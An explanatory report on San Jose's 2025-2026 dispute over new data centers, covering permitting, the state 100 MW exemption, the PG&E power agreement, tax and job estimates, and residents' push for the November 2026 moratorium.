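# The dispute over new data centers in San Jose, 2025 to 2026

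## What is a data center, and who decides whether one is built in San Jose?

People in San Jose, the largest city in California's Silicon Valley, have argued for much of 2026 over new data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that store and process data. On November 17 the city council temporarily halted such projects while staff finished permanent standards (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026). The council is due to vote on the standards on December 8. Mayor Matt Mahan describes them as among the strictest anywhere. KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules* reports that many residents and environmental advocates find them too weak.

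### Inside the building

Data centers vary in layout, but their parts are much the same. One example is a campus on Great Oaks Boulevard, in the south of the city, which the California Energy Commission had to examine in full. The developer is a subsidiary of Equinix, which rents server space to other companies. The *Commission Final Decision* (2021) describes three two-story buildings of about 182,000 square feet each, with cabinets of servers on both floors and a small office wing. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment has to run whenever they do. Some sites cool with air and others with water.

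Five underground lines carry power to the campus from a substation about 2,000 feet away, owned by the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Larger sites often have their own substation. The campus also has 36 diesel backup generators in yards beside the buildings, which run during tests and when the grid fails. Each sits above a 9,200-gallon fuel tank, and the tanks hold enough fuel to run the generators for at least 30 hours. Three smaller engines power fire alarms, pumps and lighting.

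The City of San José's *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects* defines a data center narrowly, as a facility whose main business is renting server space to other companies. It uses the term "large energy-use project" for a building that draws as much power for its owner's main business, such as making chips.

A data center's size is measured by the most power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts. The three-story building that a developer wants to put up at 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road would draw up to 99 MW. A household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the California norm, draws a little under 0.7 kilowatts on average, so a constant 99 MW would match the use of about 145,000 such households. That number is on the high side, because a data center seldom runs at its maximum and homes draw several times their average on a hot evening, when the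 grid is under most strain. If each home then draws 3 kilowatts, 99 MW would supply 33,000 homes. It may be more useful to compare the building with the state's whole industry. The California Energy Commission's *Data Centers* puts data centers' share of peak demand on California's main grid at about 1,000 MW, or 2 percent, in early 2026. At 99 MW, the building would add about a tenth to that.

Artificial intelligence is the main reason developers want to build so many more data centers. Training a generative model, a program that writes text or makes images on request, keeps thousands of power-hungry processors busy for weeks or months, and every answer the model gives afterwards takes more computing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that wants tighter state rules, dates the surge in demand to the spread of these models from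 2022. The Energy Commission expects data center demand to reach 4,500 MW, or 9 percent of the grid's peak, by 2040. PG&E has applications for about 10,000 MW, but developers often file speculative requests, and nobody knows how many of the projects will be built. PG&E's plans for San Jose alone include enough capacity to raise the city's electricity use to almost three times its current peak, according to Local News Matters' *San Jose's AI data center surge could triple energy demand* (2025).

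### From application to construction

Under the rules in force before December 2026, which the new standards may change, a developer starts with the zoning code, which lists the uses each district allows outright and those that need a permit. In an industrial park, a data center needs a special use permit. The developer files plans with the city's planning division, which has 30 days to point out anything missing. If it misses that deadline, the application counts as complete. Other departments comment, a sign goes up on the site, and the city may call a community meeting. Neighbors have the most influence over a design at this early stage. The City of San José's *Guide to Public Hearings on Proposed Developments* warns that changing a project is difficult by the time of the formal hearing.

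The next step is environmental review. The California Environmental Quality Act, passed in 1970, requires public agencies to study how a project would affect the environment before they approve it. For a large project, the agency in charge, known as the lead agency, prepares an environmental impact report that describes the significant effects, ways to reduce them, and alternatives to the project. Some smaller projects are exempt.

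In July 2026, the planning director used the exemption for building on urban land to approve a data center in an existing 97,800-square-foot research building at 300 Holger Way, with a mobile home park to the southeast. The exemption applies to sites under five acres, and this one covers 4.86. According to the City of San José's *Special Use Permit* for the address, the developer asked only to fit out the interior with data racks. The application included no generators or mechanical equipment, so staff reasonably concluded that the project as filed would cause no substantial noise, vibration or air pollution. But a data center typically needs its own cooling and backup power, and the permit leaves any generators to later applications. The exemption therefore let the city accept the building's use as a data center before anyone had studied the machinery most likely to bother the neighbors.

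The planning director, or a deputy, then holds a public hearing. The city must mail notice to owners and occupants within 300 feet, and for Holger Way it extended this to 500 feet. To grant the permit, the director has to find that the project fits the city's General Plan, zoning and policies, that streets and utilities can serve the site, and that the use will not harm the health, safety or property of people nearby. The director can refuse the permit, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on noise and hours of work. According to the city's guide, decision-makers typically approve a project that follows the rules, even when neighbors oppose it. The hearing does not decide whether San Jose should have more data centers at all, so residents who object to them in general have little to gain there and have to ask the council to change the rules.

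The applicant, or any owner or tenant of property within 1,000 feet, has ten days to appeal. The Planning Commission, whose members the council appoints, hears the case afresh. Its decision on a special use permit is normally final, so a neighbor who appeals only the permit does not get a hearing before elected officials. The City of San José's *Administration and Permits*, a chapter of the zoning code, makes two exceptions. The council hears the case if someone appeals the environmental clearance as well as the permit. The council also makes the initial decision when a project needs an environmental impact report and its design omits some of the measures that would bring its effects below the level the law treats as significant.

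The special use permit takes effect once the appeal period has passed and the developer has paid the fees. The developer still needs a building permit for construction, and building, fire and public works staff check the detailed plans before issuing it. The special use permit lapses if the developer has not started within two years, and the city can revoke it if the owner breaks its conditions or creates a nuisance.

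A permit decision usually takes four to eight months, according to the City of San José's leaflet *Special Use Permits and Conditional Use Permits* (2018). Data centers have taken longer. The first Great Oaks permit took 18 months, a 91 MW project on Trade Zone Boulevard took nearly 15 months, and Microsoft's 99 MW site in Alviso, at the city's northern edge, took more than five years.

Some data centers need a permit other than a special use permit. Microsoft's needed a conditional use permit. The Planning Commission rules on those first, and the council hears any appeal. Applicants for three downtown projects that would combine servers with apartment towers are seeking planned development permits, under rules specific to each site.

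The council's larger power is to adopt changes to the zoning code and the General Plan, on which the Planning Commission only advises. The mayor has one of the council's eleven votes and no separate say over a permit. Mahan's influence has come through setting the agenda. In June 2026, a council committee told the city manager to draft standards for data centers based on a memo by Mahan and several councilmembers, according to San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers*.

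### The Energy Commission and the 100 MW line

The California Energy Commission, a state agency, gets involved because of the backup generators. Under state law, only the commission can license a thermal power plant (one that makes electricity from heat, usually by burning fuel) with a capacity of 50 MW or more. A site's diesel generators together count as one thermal plant, even if they never supply the grid. The commission has no authority over data centers themselves, and it has no licensing role if the generators total less than 50 MW.

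If the generators' capacity exceeds 100 MW, the developer needs a full state license, and the commission keeps monitoring the plant after it opens. Between 50 and 100 MW, the developer can apply for a Small Power Plant Exemption. The commission grants one if it finds that the generators' capacity does not exceed 100 MW and that the project will do no substantial harm to the environment or energy resources. While it considers the application, the commission replaces the city as lead agency and must study the whole project, including the servers and cooling. The exemption does not authorize construction. The developer still needs local permits, and the city relies on the commission's environmental report when deciding whether to grant them.

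Capital & Main, a California news outlet, contrasts this with the full license, for which the commission holds several evidentiary hearings, and describes the exemption as a shift of responsibility to cities. The exemption does shift responsibility, but the state still examines projects before exempting them. The Great Oaks exemption took 21 months, from March 2020 to December 2021. The commission's staff wrote a full environmental impact report, and one intervenor, Robert Sarvey, contested its treatment of air pollution at an evidentiary hearing where no member of the public commented. All five commissioners voted for the exemption. The developer then needed the planning director's permission to install 36 generators instead of the 21 in its original permit. The city can also request changes of its own. After the commission finished its report on Microsoft's site in 2022, the City of San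 José asked for changes to the roads and utility works, which led to further environmental study.

San Jose's data centers cluster just below the 100 MW threshold. The figures come from the city's project list, except Orchard Parkway's, which is the backup capacity listed in the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Preparation of a Draft Environmental Impact Report*.

| Site | Maximum power | Status with the city |
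|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks Boulevard (Equinix) | 99 MW | Approved January 2017 |
| Trade Zone Boulevard | 91 MW | Approved May 2023 |
| Alviso (Microsoft) | 99 MW | Approved April 2025 |
| Orchard Parkway | 97.8 MW | Under review |
| Silver Creek Valley Road | 99 MW | Under review since July 2026 |

The exemption is very probably why some projects are sized at 98 or 99 MW, since customers' needs alone seem unlikely to produce such figures. The 36 main generators at Great Oaks have a combined peak rating of 117 MW, but the commission counted them as 99 MW because the campus's electrical equipment physically limits what the buildings can draw and the generators have no connection to the grid. Under the exemption, the owner must return to the commission before altering the site in a way that raises demand above 99 MW. Vantage Data Centers obtained the same treatment for its McLaren site in neighboring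 Santa Clara, where 47 generators with a combined peak of 129 MW count as 98.67 MW.

In 2024 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, sponsored a bill to raise the exemption's 100 MW ceiling for data center backup plants, which suggests that the ceiling constrained its members. The California Senate's *SB 1298 analysis* gives the proposed ceiling as 200 MW, and a later version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1298*, lowered it to 150 MW. The ceiling was still 100 MW in 2026.

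The Union of Concerned Scientists is more guarded, writing that the exemption "partly explains" why every existing data center in California uses less than 100 MW. It counts 19 data centers that have applied to the commission, with an average peak demand of 92 MW. Only plants between 50 and 100 MW can apply, so if sizes were spread evenly across that range, the average would be about 75 MW. The higher actual average suggests that many developers would build larger if they could do so on the same terms. Land, available grid capacity and customers' needs must also matter, and they more likely explain the 91 MW project, which is 9 MW below the limit, and the many California data centers that are far smaller.

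Two projects that San Jose does not class as data centers loosely fit the pattern. A research building on Rue Ferrari, which the city approved in December 2025 with backup generators, has a maximum of 49 MW, just below the level at which state review begins. A research complex on Disk Drive would have electrical equipment for 250 MW, but the state limit applies to generator capacity, and the city's entry for the complex lists no backup generators.

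### What the city does not control

A developer with a permit from San Jose also needs approval from agencies that the city council does not control. The Bay Area Air Quality Management District regulates fixed sources of air pollution across the region, so a data center's generators need its permit. For sites near the airport, such as Orchard Parkway, the Federal Aviation Administration also reviews building heights.

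The city has even less control over electricity. The California Public Utilities Commission, a state body separate from the Energy Commission, regulates PG&E's rates and the terms on which large customers connect to its lines. Both the commission and the city had to approve the substation that serves Great Oaks. San Jose has some say over where the power comes from, because its public electricity supplier, San José Clean Energy, can sell to a data center over PG&E's wires. But PG&E's construction schedule largely determines when a finished building can get power, so the city sought a contract that commits the utility to timelines, which became the implementation agreement of July 2025.

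## Why did San Jose seek data centers, and what does it gain?

San Jose signed the implementation agreement after nearly two years of considering whether to compete with PG&E. City officials wanted to attract large new electricity customers, including data centers, but PG&E was taking years to connect them.

### The plan for a city-run utility

On October 3, 2023, the council voted unanimously to create San José Power, a city-run electric utility that existed only on paper. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the vote an initial step toward service in very limited areas.

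PG&E had filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and was putting wildfire safety ahead of new connections. New projects faced a backlog of up to seven years, according to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight. In neighboring Santa Clara, the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, charged businesses over 30 percent less than investor-owned utilities such as PG&E. Councilmember David Cohen, who represents North San Jose, cited that utility as one reason Santa Clara had become the hub for data centers.

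San José Power would have left most of the city with PG&E. The city's question-and-answer page, *San José Power*, lists the likely customers as city facilities, such as the airport, and new developments in North San Jose and around Diridon Station, the main rail hub. The power would have come over two high-voltage lines due in 2028. An early study estimated savings of 15 to 25 percent.

PG&E objected that a utility for a few very large customers could not confine its costs to those customers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained that nobody had said which area the utility would serve. Both objections were valid, but the city still needed someone to pay for the infrastructure. By late 2024 it was looking for a private developer to pay for it in return for cheaper electricity over the long term.

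Even so, the plan gave the city leverage. In December 2024, Deputy City Manager Kip Harkness told San José Spotlight that PG&E would like the city to shelve San José Power, and that there was "a little bit of a bake off" between the two options. Early in 2025, the council voted unanimously to negotiate with PG&E. Mahan and four councilmembers also wanted to keep the option of working with LS Power, the company building the new lines, so that the city would not depend on PG&E alone, according to San José Spotlight. Later that year, officials paused the municipal utility, according to CoStar's *PG&E invests to meet surging demand for Silicon Valley data centers*.

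### What PG&E agreed to do

The City of San José (2025) announced its implementation agreement with PG&E on July 25, 2025, calling it the first of its kind between the utility and any municipality it serves. The contract sets milestones and timelines for delivering power to large customers of any kind, including factories. PG&E is to supply 12 projects by 2030 and make the grid improvements they need. The first ten are in North San Jose, downtown and Edenvale, an area in the south of the city. Together they total 880 MW, about 80 percent of what the city uses now, according to GovTech's *Data Center First to Connect Under San Jose, PG&E Deal*.

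City Manager Jennifer Maguire called PG&E's commitments binding, but the city's announcement mentions no penalty for a missed deadline. If the contract has none, the city's main recourse may be to revive San José Power, which would take years to deliver anything.

PG&E also pays for six city staff posts. When the council opened negotiations, it wanted two to handle economic development and oversight and four to go to the public works department. The six coordinate projects and help move them through approval and construction. In Local News Matters' *As San Jose eyes new data centers, residents push back* (2026), Erica Garaffo, who works with large power users in the city manager's office, said data centers get no "pre-approval or a fast-track for approval." That is true of the permit, since the agreement leaves the hearings and environmental review in place. But PG&E gains a large customer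 whenever a data center opens, and it pays the people whose job is to help that happen. Residents have some reason to be wary of the arrangement even if the staff do nothing wrong.

Besides electricity, the City of San José's *Powering San José's Tech Future* (2025) advertises industrial land that is cheaper than in comparable Bay Area markets, recycled water that costs less than drinking water, and more than 40 headquarters of Fortune 500 technology companies within 25 miles. Being close to customers helps with services that need a fast response, but it matters much less for training AI models, which companies can do almost anywhere with enough power.

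### The new transmission lines

LS Power is building two 1,000 MW power lines and plans to have them running in mid-2028, according to *Powering San José*, a city web page for developers. San Jose uses about 1,000 MW on average, so officials speak of the added 2,000 MW as tripling the city's capacity.

San Jose will not get all the power from the lines. Garaffo acknowledged in 2024 that some would go to Santa Clara, and a Silicon Valley Power map shows one line ending at a station on Santa Clara's own network. The lines also can't serve a data center until PG&E builds connections to them. PG&E proposes $1.5 billion of improvements across the South Bay, including building three new substations in San Jose and expanding two downtown. There is a separate dispute over who will pay for the lines and the improvements.

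By July 2025, data center developers had asked PG&E for nearly 2,000 MW in the San Jose area, about as much as the new lines can carry. If every project went ahead at full size, the lines would have little capacity left for factories, homes or electric cars.

That is unlikely to happen. Data centers across California have asked utilities for 18,700 MW, but the state forecasts they will need 4,000 to 6,000 MW by 2040, Local News Matters reported. The same proportion in San Jose, between a fifth and a third, would be about 430 to 640 MW. San José Clean Energy's director, Lori Mitchell, does not want to buy more power before knowing which projects developers will build.

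San Jose could do better than the state average because it expects to have spare capacity when Santa Clara, its main competitor, does not. Santa Clara has more than 50 operating data centers, and its officials said in 2025 that they had been turning new ones away for lack of grid capacity. The city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, expects to take five to ten years to go from 700 MW to 1,300 MW.

### Equinix, the first project to get power

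On January 21, 2026, Mahan joined executives from PG&E and Equinix to open a building called SV12 on the Great Oaks Boulevard campus. PG&E had doubled the capacity of the nearby Santa Teresa substation, and Equinix paid for the upgrade. The connection added 20 MW and brought the site to 40 MW. Mahan estimated the gain to the city's general fund at about $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for 12 police officers or 25 units of interim housing for homeless people.

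PG&E (2026) presented the opening as a promise kept within six months of signing. The agreement was probably only part of the reason, since PG&E's account manager described the connection as the result of "years of meticulous planning," and much of that work must have come before the contract. Nine years after the city approved the campus for 99 MW, the site had power for 40 percent of that.

Sources differ on what the $2.5 million revenue figure covers. GovTech describes it as additional revenue from the expansion, while PG&E quotes Mahan attributing it to the data center, which now has access to 40 MW. A city memo estimates that a 99 MW data center would bring in $3.5 million to $6.4 million a year, or about $35,000 to $65,000 per megawatt. At those rates, the 20 MW expansion would yield $0.7 million to $1.3 million a year, and the full 40 MW would yield $1.4 million to $2.6 million. Mahan's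 figure therefore fits the full 40 MW better, though it is near the top of that range.

### How many more are coming

Published counts of data centers in San Jose differ, mostly because they measure different things. San José Spotlight reported numbers from city staff in June 2026 and repeated them in August. The City of San José keeps a list of planning applications. In September, the Sierra Club's *San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments* (2026) gave a much larger total. All these counts predate the November halt.

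| Date in 2026 | Source | Operating | Under construction | Approved | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | City staff | About 20 | 6 | Not given | 5 |
| Late July | City's project list | Not given | Not given | 3 | 6 |
| August | City staff | About 20 | 6 | Not given | 5 |
| September | Sierra Club | Not given | 34 "in the pipeline," at all stages | | |

The August figure of five applications under review was probably out of date. The July list has six. Five date from before June, and the sixth, for Silver Creek Valley Road, arrived on July 13. The July list also left out 300 Holger Way, which brings the number of approved projects to four.

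The figure of six data centers under construction is harder to explain, because the list had only three approved projects. Staff may have been counting buildings. The three projects have seven buildings in total, which leaves six others if SV12 is one of the seven. The match could be a coincidence, and some of the six data centers under construction may have older permits that are not on the list.

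The Sierra Club's count of 34 projects must include many for which nobody has filed a planning application. The city's list had 11 entries in July, including two large energy-use projects, so at least 23 of the 34 were not on it. The Sierra Club objects that the city has not disclosed the details of most of these projects while its staff keep working on them with developers. Early talks often fail, so the count is a poor forecast of how many data centers San Jose will get, but a better measure of how much is under discussion before the public can comment.

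The largest known project at this early stage is on 159 acres of city-owned land near the regional wastewater plant and the Alviso neighborhood. In November 2025 the council chose Prologis, an industrial property company, to develop it. Construction Owners' *San Jose Picks Prologis for 400MW Data Center Campus* (2025) gives the size as 396 MW of data centers and 100 MW of manufacturing. The data centers would occupy four buildings, averaging 99 MW each. Marcos Espinoza, president of the community group Alviso in Action, said in April 2026 that the city had not contacted any residents about the plan. Garaffo replied that there were no official plans to comment on yet.

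### What the city would collect

The city estimates that each data center will pay it $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in utility and property taxes once fully operational. That estimate is close to the memo's range for a 99 MW site. If all 12 projects in the agreement paid that much, the city would collect about $41 million to $82 million a year.

San Jose's general fund, which pays for everyday services such as police, libraries and parks, is well over $1 billion a year. If it were exactly $1 billion, a single project would add 0.3 to 0.7 percent and all 12 would add 4 to 8 percent, so the true shares are smaller. One data center would make almost no difference to the budget, but a dozen would help noticeably. GovTech reported in January 2026 that the city expected a shortfall because costs were rising and revenue was not.

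But the total for 12 projects is probably too high. The agreement covers large customers in general, so some of the 12 may not be data centers, and some are much smaller than 99 MW. At the memo's rates per megawatt, the first ten projects would bring in $31 million to $57 million a year at full size. If San Jose's data centers draw only 430 to 640 MW, in line with the state forecast, they would bring in about $15 million to $41 million a year at the same rates. Utility tax also depends on how much electricity a site buys, so a half-empty building brings in far less than a full one.

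These estimates can be checked against revenue in Santa Clara, which already has the data center industry San Jose wants. Silicon Valley Power pays about $33 million a year into Santa Clara's general fund in place of taxes, and about $16 million of that comes from data centers, according to the City of Santa Clara. The city also receives $200,000 to $400,000 of the property tax data centers pay, part of about $5 million in sales and use tax, and some business license tax.

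With some 55 data centers in Santa Clara, the $16 million comes to about $300,000 each, less than a tenth of San Jose's lowest estimate. Most of that gap seems to exist because Santa Clara's data centers are smaller. Data centers account for about half of Silicon Valley Power's sales revenue. If they also use about half of its 700 MW capacity, Santa Clara collects around $46,000 per megawatt, within San Jose's range of $35,000 to $65,000. The comparison is rough because the data centers' share of revenue may differ from their share of power, but it suggests San Jose's estimate for a full 99 MW site is reasonable.

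San Jose would have to build a lot of data center capacity to collect $41 million to $82 million, which is two and a half to five times what Santa Clara's general fund gets from data centers through its utility, Silicon Valley Power. San Jose's first ten projects alone would draw more power than that utility can now supply to all its customers.

Ellina Yin, who leads the civic group Dreaming Collaborative, dismissed the city's case as "unproven or non-binding promises of economic benefits." A petition she organized had drawn more than 800 signatures by April 2026. The tax rates are reasonably well supported. Her criticism of the totals is stronger, because developers don't have to build data centers or fill the ones they build with servers.

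### Jobs and other uses for the land

Most of the jobs data centers bring are in construction. The company behind the 91 MW project on Trade Zone Boulevard expected to create 700 union construction jobs and almost 200 permanent ones, according to Baxtel's *North San Jose Slated to Receive New Data Centers*. Some of the permanent jobs would be in a manufacturing building of about 137,000 square feet on the same site, so the two data centers would employ fewer than 200 people, perhaps far fewer. Even 200 would be one worker for every 2,600 square feet of data center, and an office typically has several times as many in the same space.

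PG&E's job estimates are far higher. It expects to connect 15 data centers in the South Bay within five years and says they will create 25,000 jobs, an average of nearly 1,700 each. The Trade Zone developer expected about 900, including construction workers who leave when the work is done. PG&E's total may include jobs at suppliers and other businesses, and it does not separate temporary jobs from permanent ones. The total is therefore little help in estimating how many people San Jose's data centers would employ ten years from now.

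Data centers employ few people, which has some advantages for the city's budget. Santa Clara argues that they bring in steady revenue without the demand for services that other land uses create. The argument has some merit, since a building with few people in it adds little traffic and needs no new schools or parks. But residents looking for work gain little once construction ends.

What the city gives up depends on the site. Data centers in San Jose mostly go on land zoned for industry or employment, where the likely alternatives are factories, laboratories, warehouses and offices. Housing would usually require rezoning. At Holger Way, servers would fill a research building. On the Prologis site, city staff ruled out homes and shops, and the plan already includes manufacturing. Residents worry about nearby habitat for burrowing owls, which is a reason to leave some of the land undeveloped.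 In 2026 the council voted to move forward with rezoning a former IBM property. The Sierra Club opposed the rezoning because it would allow data centers there.

A data center may help get housing built downtown. The three projects under review there include 1,900 apartments in total. The developer of 323 Terraine Street has asked for permission to build 345 homes with either a data center or a parking garage that could later become offices. Rent from the data center might help pay for the apartments, though neither the city nor the developer has to show that it would.

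Data centers also vary widely in how much land they use. Equinix's campus fits 99 MW on 18.6 acres, while Microsoft's site in Alviso uses 64.6 acres for the same amount of power. If each paid the $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year that the city estimates, the city would collect about $180,000 to $370,000 an acre each year from Equinix and about $50,000 to $105,000 from Microsoft. Another employer could more easily match the tax revenue on a site as spread out as Microsoft's, and could offer many more permanent jobs.

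When SV12 opened, Mahan promised guaranteed power to chip factories and other manufacturers as well as data centers. If data centers take most of the new capacity first, a manufacturer that arrives in the 2030s could face the kind of wait that led the city to consider its own utility in 2023.

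## What happened at City Hall on October 15, 2026, and what did each side want?

On October 15, 2026, hundreds of people came to San Jose City Hall for a community meeting on data centers, and many called for a moratorium, a temporary halt on new ones. Local groups had been asking for a pause for almost six months. City staff were there to present their draft standards.

### From April to September

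Sierra Club's *Pause All Data Center Proposals to Allow for Community Outreach* (2026) is an April 20 letter to the council from the club's Loma Prieta chapter, Green Foothills, the Santa Clara Valley Bird Alliance, Mothers Out Front Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action. The groups asked the city to stop processing all data center proposals, and all related planning, until it had completed "robust, equitable, and inclusive community outreach." They wanted staff to visit each affected neighborhood and work in several languages, because many working people can't get to council meetings and had no way to comment remotely. They also asked for a thorough environmental review of every project, even where state law does not require one. In July the city instead approved a data center at 300 Holger Way under an exemption.

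The day after the letter, the council reviewed its plans to attract large power users. Local News Matters reported that one angry resident after another spoke at what might otherwise have been a routine session. Opponents feared that by the time the city invited comments on the Prologis campus near Alviso, the project would be too far along for them to change it. "Once they have their mind set, there is no changing the city's mind," said Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action.

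In May, Mahan and Councilmembers David Cohen, Peter Ortiz and Domingo Candelas proposed that staff write standards for all data centers. The council's Rules and Open Government Committee unanimously approved the proposal on June 10. According to San José Spotlight, the four wanted a flexible framework that would support economic growth and responsible development. Dash Leeds, the Sierra Club chapter's conservation coordinator, feared that the city's standards "could merely streamline the data center approval process." He wanted a pause and wanted residents to write the standards.

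By August, several groups were asking for an emergency moratorium while staff drafted the new standards. Linda Hutchins-Knowles, co-founder of Mothers Out Front Silicon Valley, told Local News Matters that without one, some projects would get in under the old rules. The council committee instead advanced a proposal under which the city would put the standards in place and then reassess projects already under way. A spokesperson for the city manager's office told San José Spotlight that the city would "maximize the number of projects" under the new standards, but this does not commit the city to including all of them.

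Mahan opened the first public listening session, on August 19, by saying "we are not here tonight to persuade you to be pro-data center." KTVU's *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers* (2026) describes the speakers as overwhelmingly opposed to more data centers. They worried about the power grid, water in a long drought, and pollution near their children. Some asked the city to halt new projects until the rules were final. One person said that a halt "would reassure the community that you're listening," but officials gave no sign that they were considering it.

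San Jose Inside reported that the city planned to follow this with small working sessions and roundtables through September for residents, unions, environmental advocates and developers. Angelina Cayabyab, a resident who used to work for the regional air district, wanted developers to disclose whether a data center would run AI, which affects how much water it uses and how often its generators run. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda had said in June that the city doesn't know whether a data center will run AI unless the developer volunteers it.

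### The October 15 meeting

Opponents rallied outside City Hall before the meeting. *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns* (Gaines, 2026) reports that hundreds attended, including faith leaders and youth activists. Ellina Yin of the Dreaming Collaborative spoke about emissions from backup generators. Kylie Clark, policy director at the Silicon Valley Council of Nonprofits, said residents could at least expect a government that "does not blindly follow corporations and billionaires into the unknown."

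Inside City Hall, senior staff presented the draft data center standards, which included requirements such as recycled water and sound dampeners. Business groups and union members who build data centers praised the draft. Residents and community groups wanted the city to stop approving projects and taking applications, according to KQED's *As San José Tries to Regulate Data Centers*. They said the draft would not do enough to protect them from pollution, constant noise and higher local temperatures. Chu (2026) reports much the same from residents and advocates in *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short*.

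City staff had come to discuss how developers should build data centers, but much of the audience wanted to discuss whether the city should approve any for now. Suggesting changes to the draft could not settle that question, which is probably why the city's offer of stricter rules did little to calm people.

Mahan defended the expansion, Gaines reports. Four weeks later he proposed a pause himself.

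### Who wants a pause, and until when

By November, several of the groups were campaigning together as People Over Data Centers. Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, a youth-led nonprofit that works on climate education and policy, leads the coalition. The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026) also names two other groups as members: Mothers Out Front, which organizes mothers around climate policy, and Alviso in Action, whose founders live near the largest cluster of proposed projects. The Sierra Club chapter signed the April letter and has campaigned for the same things, but the article does not list it as a member. Clergy have also taken part, including the Reverend Matthew McHale, who spoke at a march in December.

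The coalition held town halls across the city's council districts. Councilmember Michael Mulcahy came to the one in District 6 on November 15 and told residents, "I'm not asking you to trust this process blindly." He left before they commented. Cohen, who represents Alviso, did not attend the town hall there the next day. His office said it had hosted a separate listening session for Alviso and had met with many groups and individuals over six months.

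The groups have not always asked for the same pause.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What the city would halt | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Sierra Club chapter and four other groups | Work on all proposals and related planning | The city completes its outreach to residents |
| August 19 | Speakers at the listening session | New projects | The rules are final |
| Early December | Mothers Out Front | Approvals | The city studies cumulative impacts, consults residents extensively and strengthens the standards |
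| December 5 | Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action | Approvals | "Much stronger standards" are in place |

The council's November pause was to last until the vote on the rules, which was roughly what the August speakers had asked for. By then residents had seen the draft rules and thought them too weak. The groups had already asked in April for an analysis of the combined effects of the 34 data centers they counted in the city's pipeline, and the city had not produced one, though city officials might reasonably complain that the demand had changed since August.

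A study of this kind would matter most in Alviso. Deborah York, who lives there, wants the city to examine the area's projects as a group before it adds what she estimates is 1,200 megawatts (MW). "Add them together, then study that number," she told The Santa Clara. Microsoft's site, the Prologis plan and a Google research complex come to about 845 MW, so York is either counting other projects too or overestimating the total. Even 845 MW is most of what the whole city now uses. An environmental impact report has to consider how one project adds to the effects of others nearby, but York wants a study that starts with the neighborhood, which the city would have to commission separately.

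A pause until such a study is finished could be long. The Energy Commission took 21 months to examine the Great Oaks campus alone. A study of many projects would go into less detail on each but could still plausibly take a year.

None of these demands is for a permanent ban, although KQED used the word "ban" in its headline about the October meeting. Some residents seem to oppose data centers under any rules. One parent told Mahan in August that they would not want one near their kids, and better standards might not change that parent's mind. The groups behind the April letter left the question of a permanent ban open, since they wanted residents to be able to refuse data centers once they knew the risks. For a developer, though, a pause with no end date may be hard to tell from a ban. A pause for a study would end when the study is published, but the two sides could argue for years about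 what counts as "much stronger standards."

### The case against a long pause

Cohen mainly argues that data centers take years to approve and build. He told the committee in June that developers do not start construction within six months of proposing one. City officials said in August that an application filed then was unlikely to be approved before the new standards were in place.

They were probably right about new applications, since permits for the city's large sites have taken more than a year. But the argument does not apply to applications that were already far along. The planning director approved Holger Way in July, the month after the committee ordered the standards, so a pause starting in June would have stopped at least one approval.

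Alice Kaufman, policy and advocacy director of Green Foothills, told San José Spotlight that if a pause wouldn't affect any proposals, "then it shouldn't be a hardship to do it, right?" Cohen warned that an immediate moratorium could seriously disrupt the local economy. A halt that delays almost nothing seems unlikely to do that unless it discourages investors. The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, argues that it would, because moratoriums signal to the industry that a community is "closed for business." That objection is fair for an open-ended halt but much weaker for a short one with a fixed end date.

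The city expects each large data center to bring in several million dollars a year. A pause would postpone that revenue, and the city would lose it permanently only if the developer gave up or went elsewhere. Many of the larger projects may have to wait anyway for transmission lines due in mid-2028, so a delay of a few months in 2026 might cost the city very little. A delay of a year or more could cost it a lot, because developers need permits long before they need full power.

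In August, Mahan said the city could not simply say no and send the industry to "states with fewer environmental safeguards." He also rejected "unfettered growth" and wanted San Jose to show other places how to regulate the industry. On this view, strict rules do more good than a halt because companies will build the data centers somewhere, and San Jose can at least require cleaner ones.

Mahan's argument works best for climate pollution, which does the same damage wherever it comes from. If a data center moves from California to a state that burns more coal, total emissions may well go up. The argument is weaker for noise and diesel exhaust, because people in Alviso would be spared both if Microsoft or Prologis built in another state, although somebody else might have to live with them. It is also mainly an argument against a ban, since a company that has spent years planning a site in San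 Jose is unlikely to leave over a pause of a few months. If a company were that easy to drive away, strict standards might drive it away too.

Cohen also said the city had already been asking developers "to basically follow what will eventually be written in the standards," and that the purpose of writing them down was to let the public know what the city expects. This may help his opponents more than him, because if he is right, the standards would not change the projects much. They would be easier to enforce than an informal request, but residents who want different data centers have reason to be disappointed.

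The residents reply that an approval is harder to reverse than a delay. A later rule change is not normally grounds for revoking a permit, and the new standards would not apply to data centers already in operation, so a project approved early could run under the old rules for decades. This seems to me the residents' best argument for a pause while the city writes its standards. It does less to justify continuing the pause afterwards, unless the standards are too weak or a study is likely to find something that would change them.

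Kaufman also warned that drafting standards without a pause gave developers "a perverse incentive" to rush their applications. There is little evidence of a rush. The Santa Clara, a student newspaper, counted ten data centers under review in early December, compared with six on the city's list in July. The newspaper may have included large energy-use projects, and some developers would have applied anyway. The August proposal to reassess pending projects should also have made rushing less attractive.

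### How Mahan's position changed

On November 12, Mahan, Cohen and Councilmembers Pamela Campos, Ortiz and Candelas proposed that the city approve no data centers until the standards were in place. In KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*, Mahan said he wanted to hold every developer to "the same high standards." The council agreed to the proposal five days later, under what Menconi calls growing public pressure.

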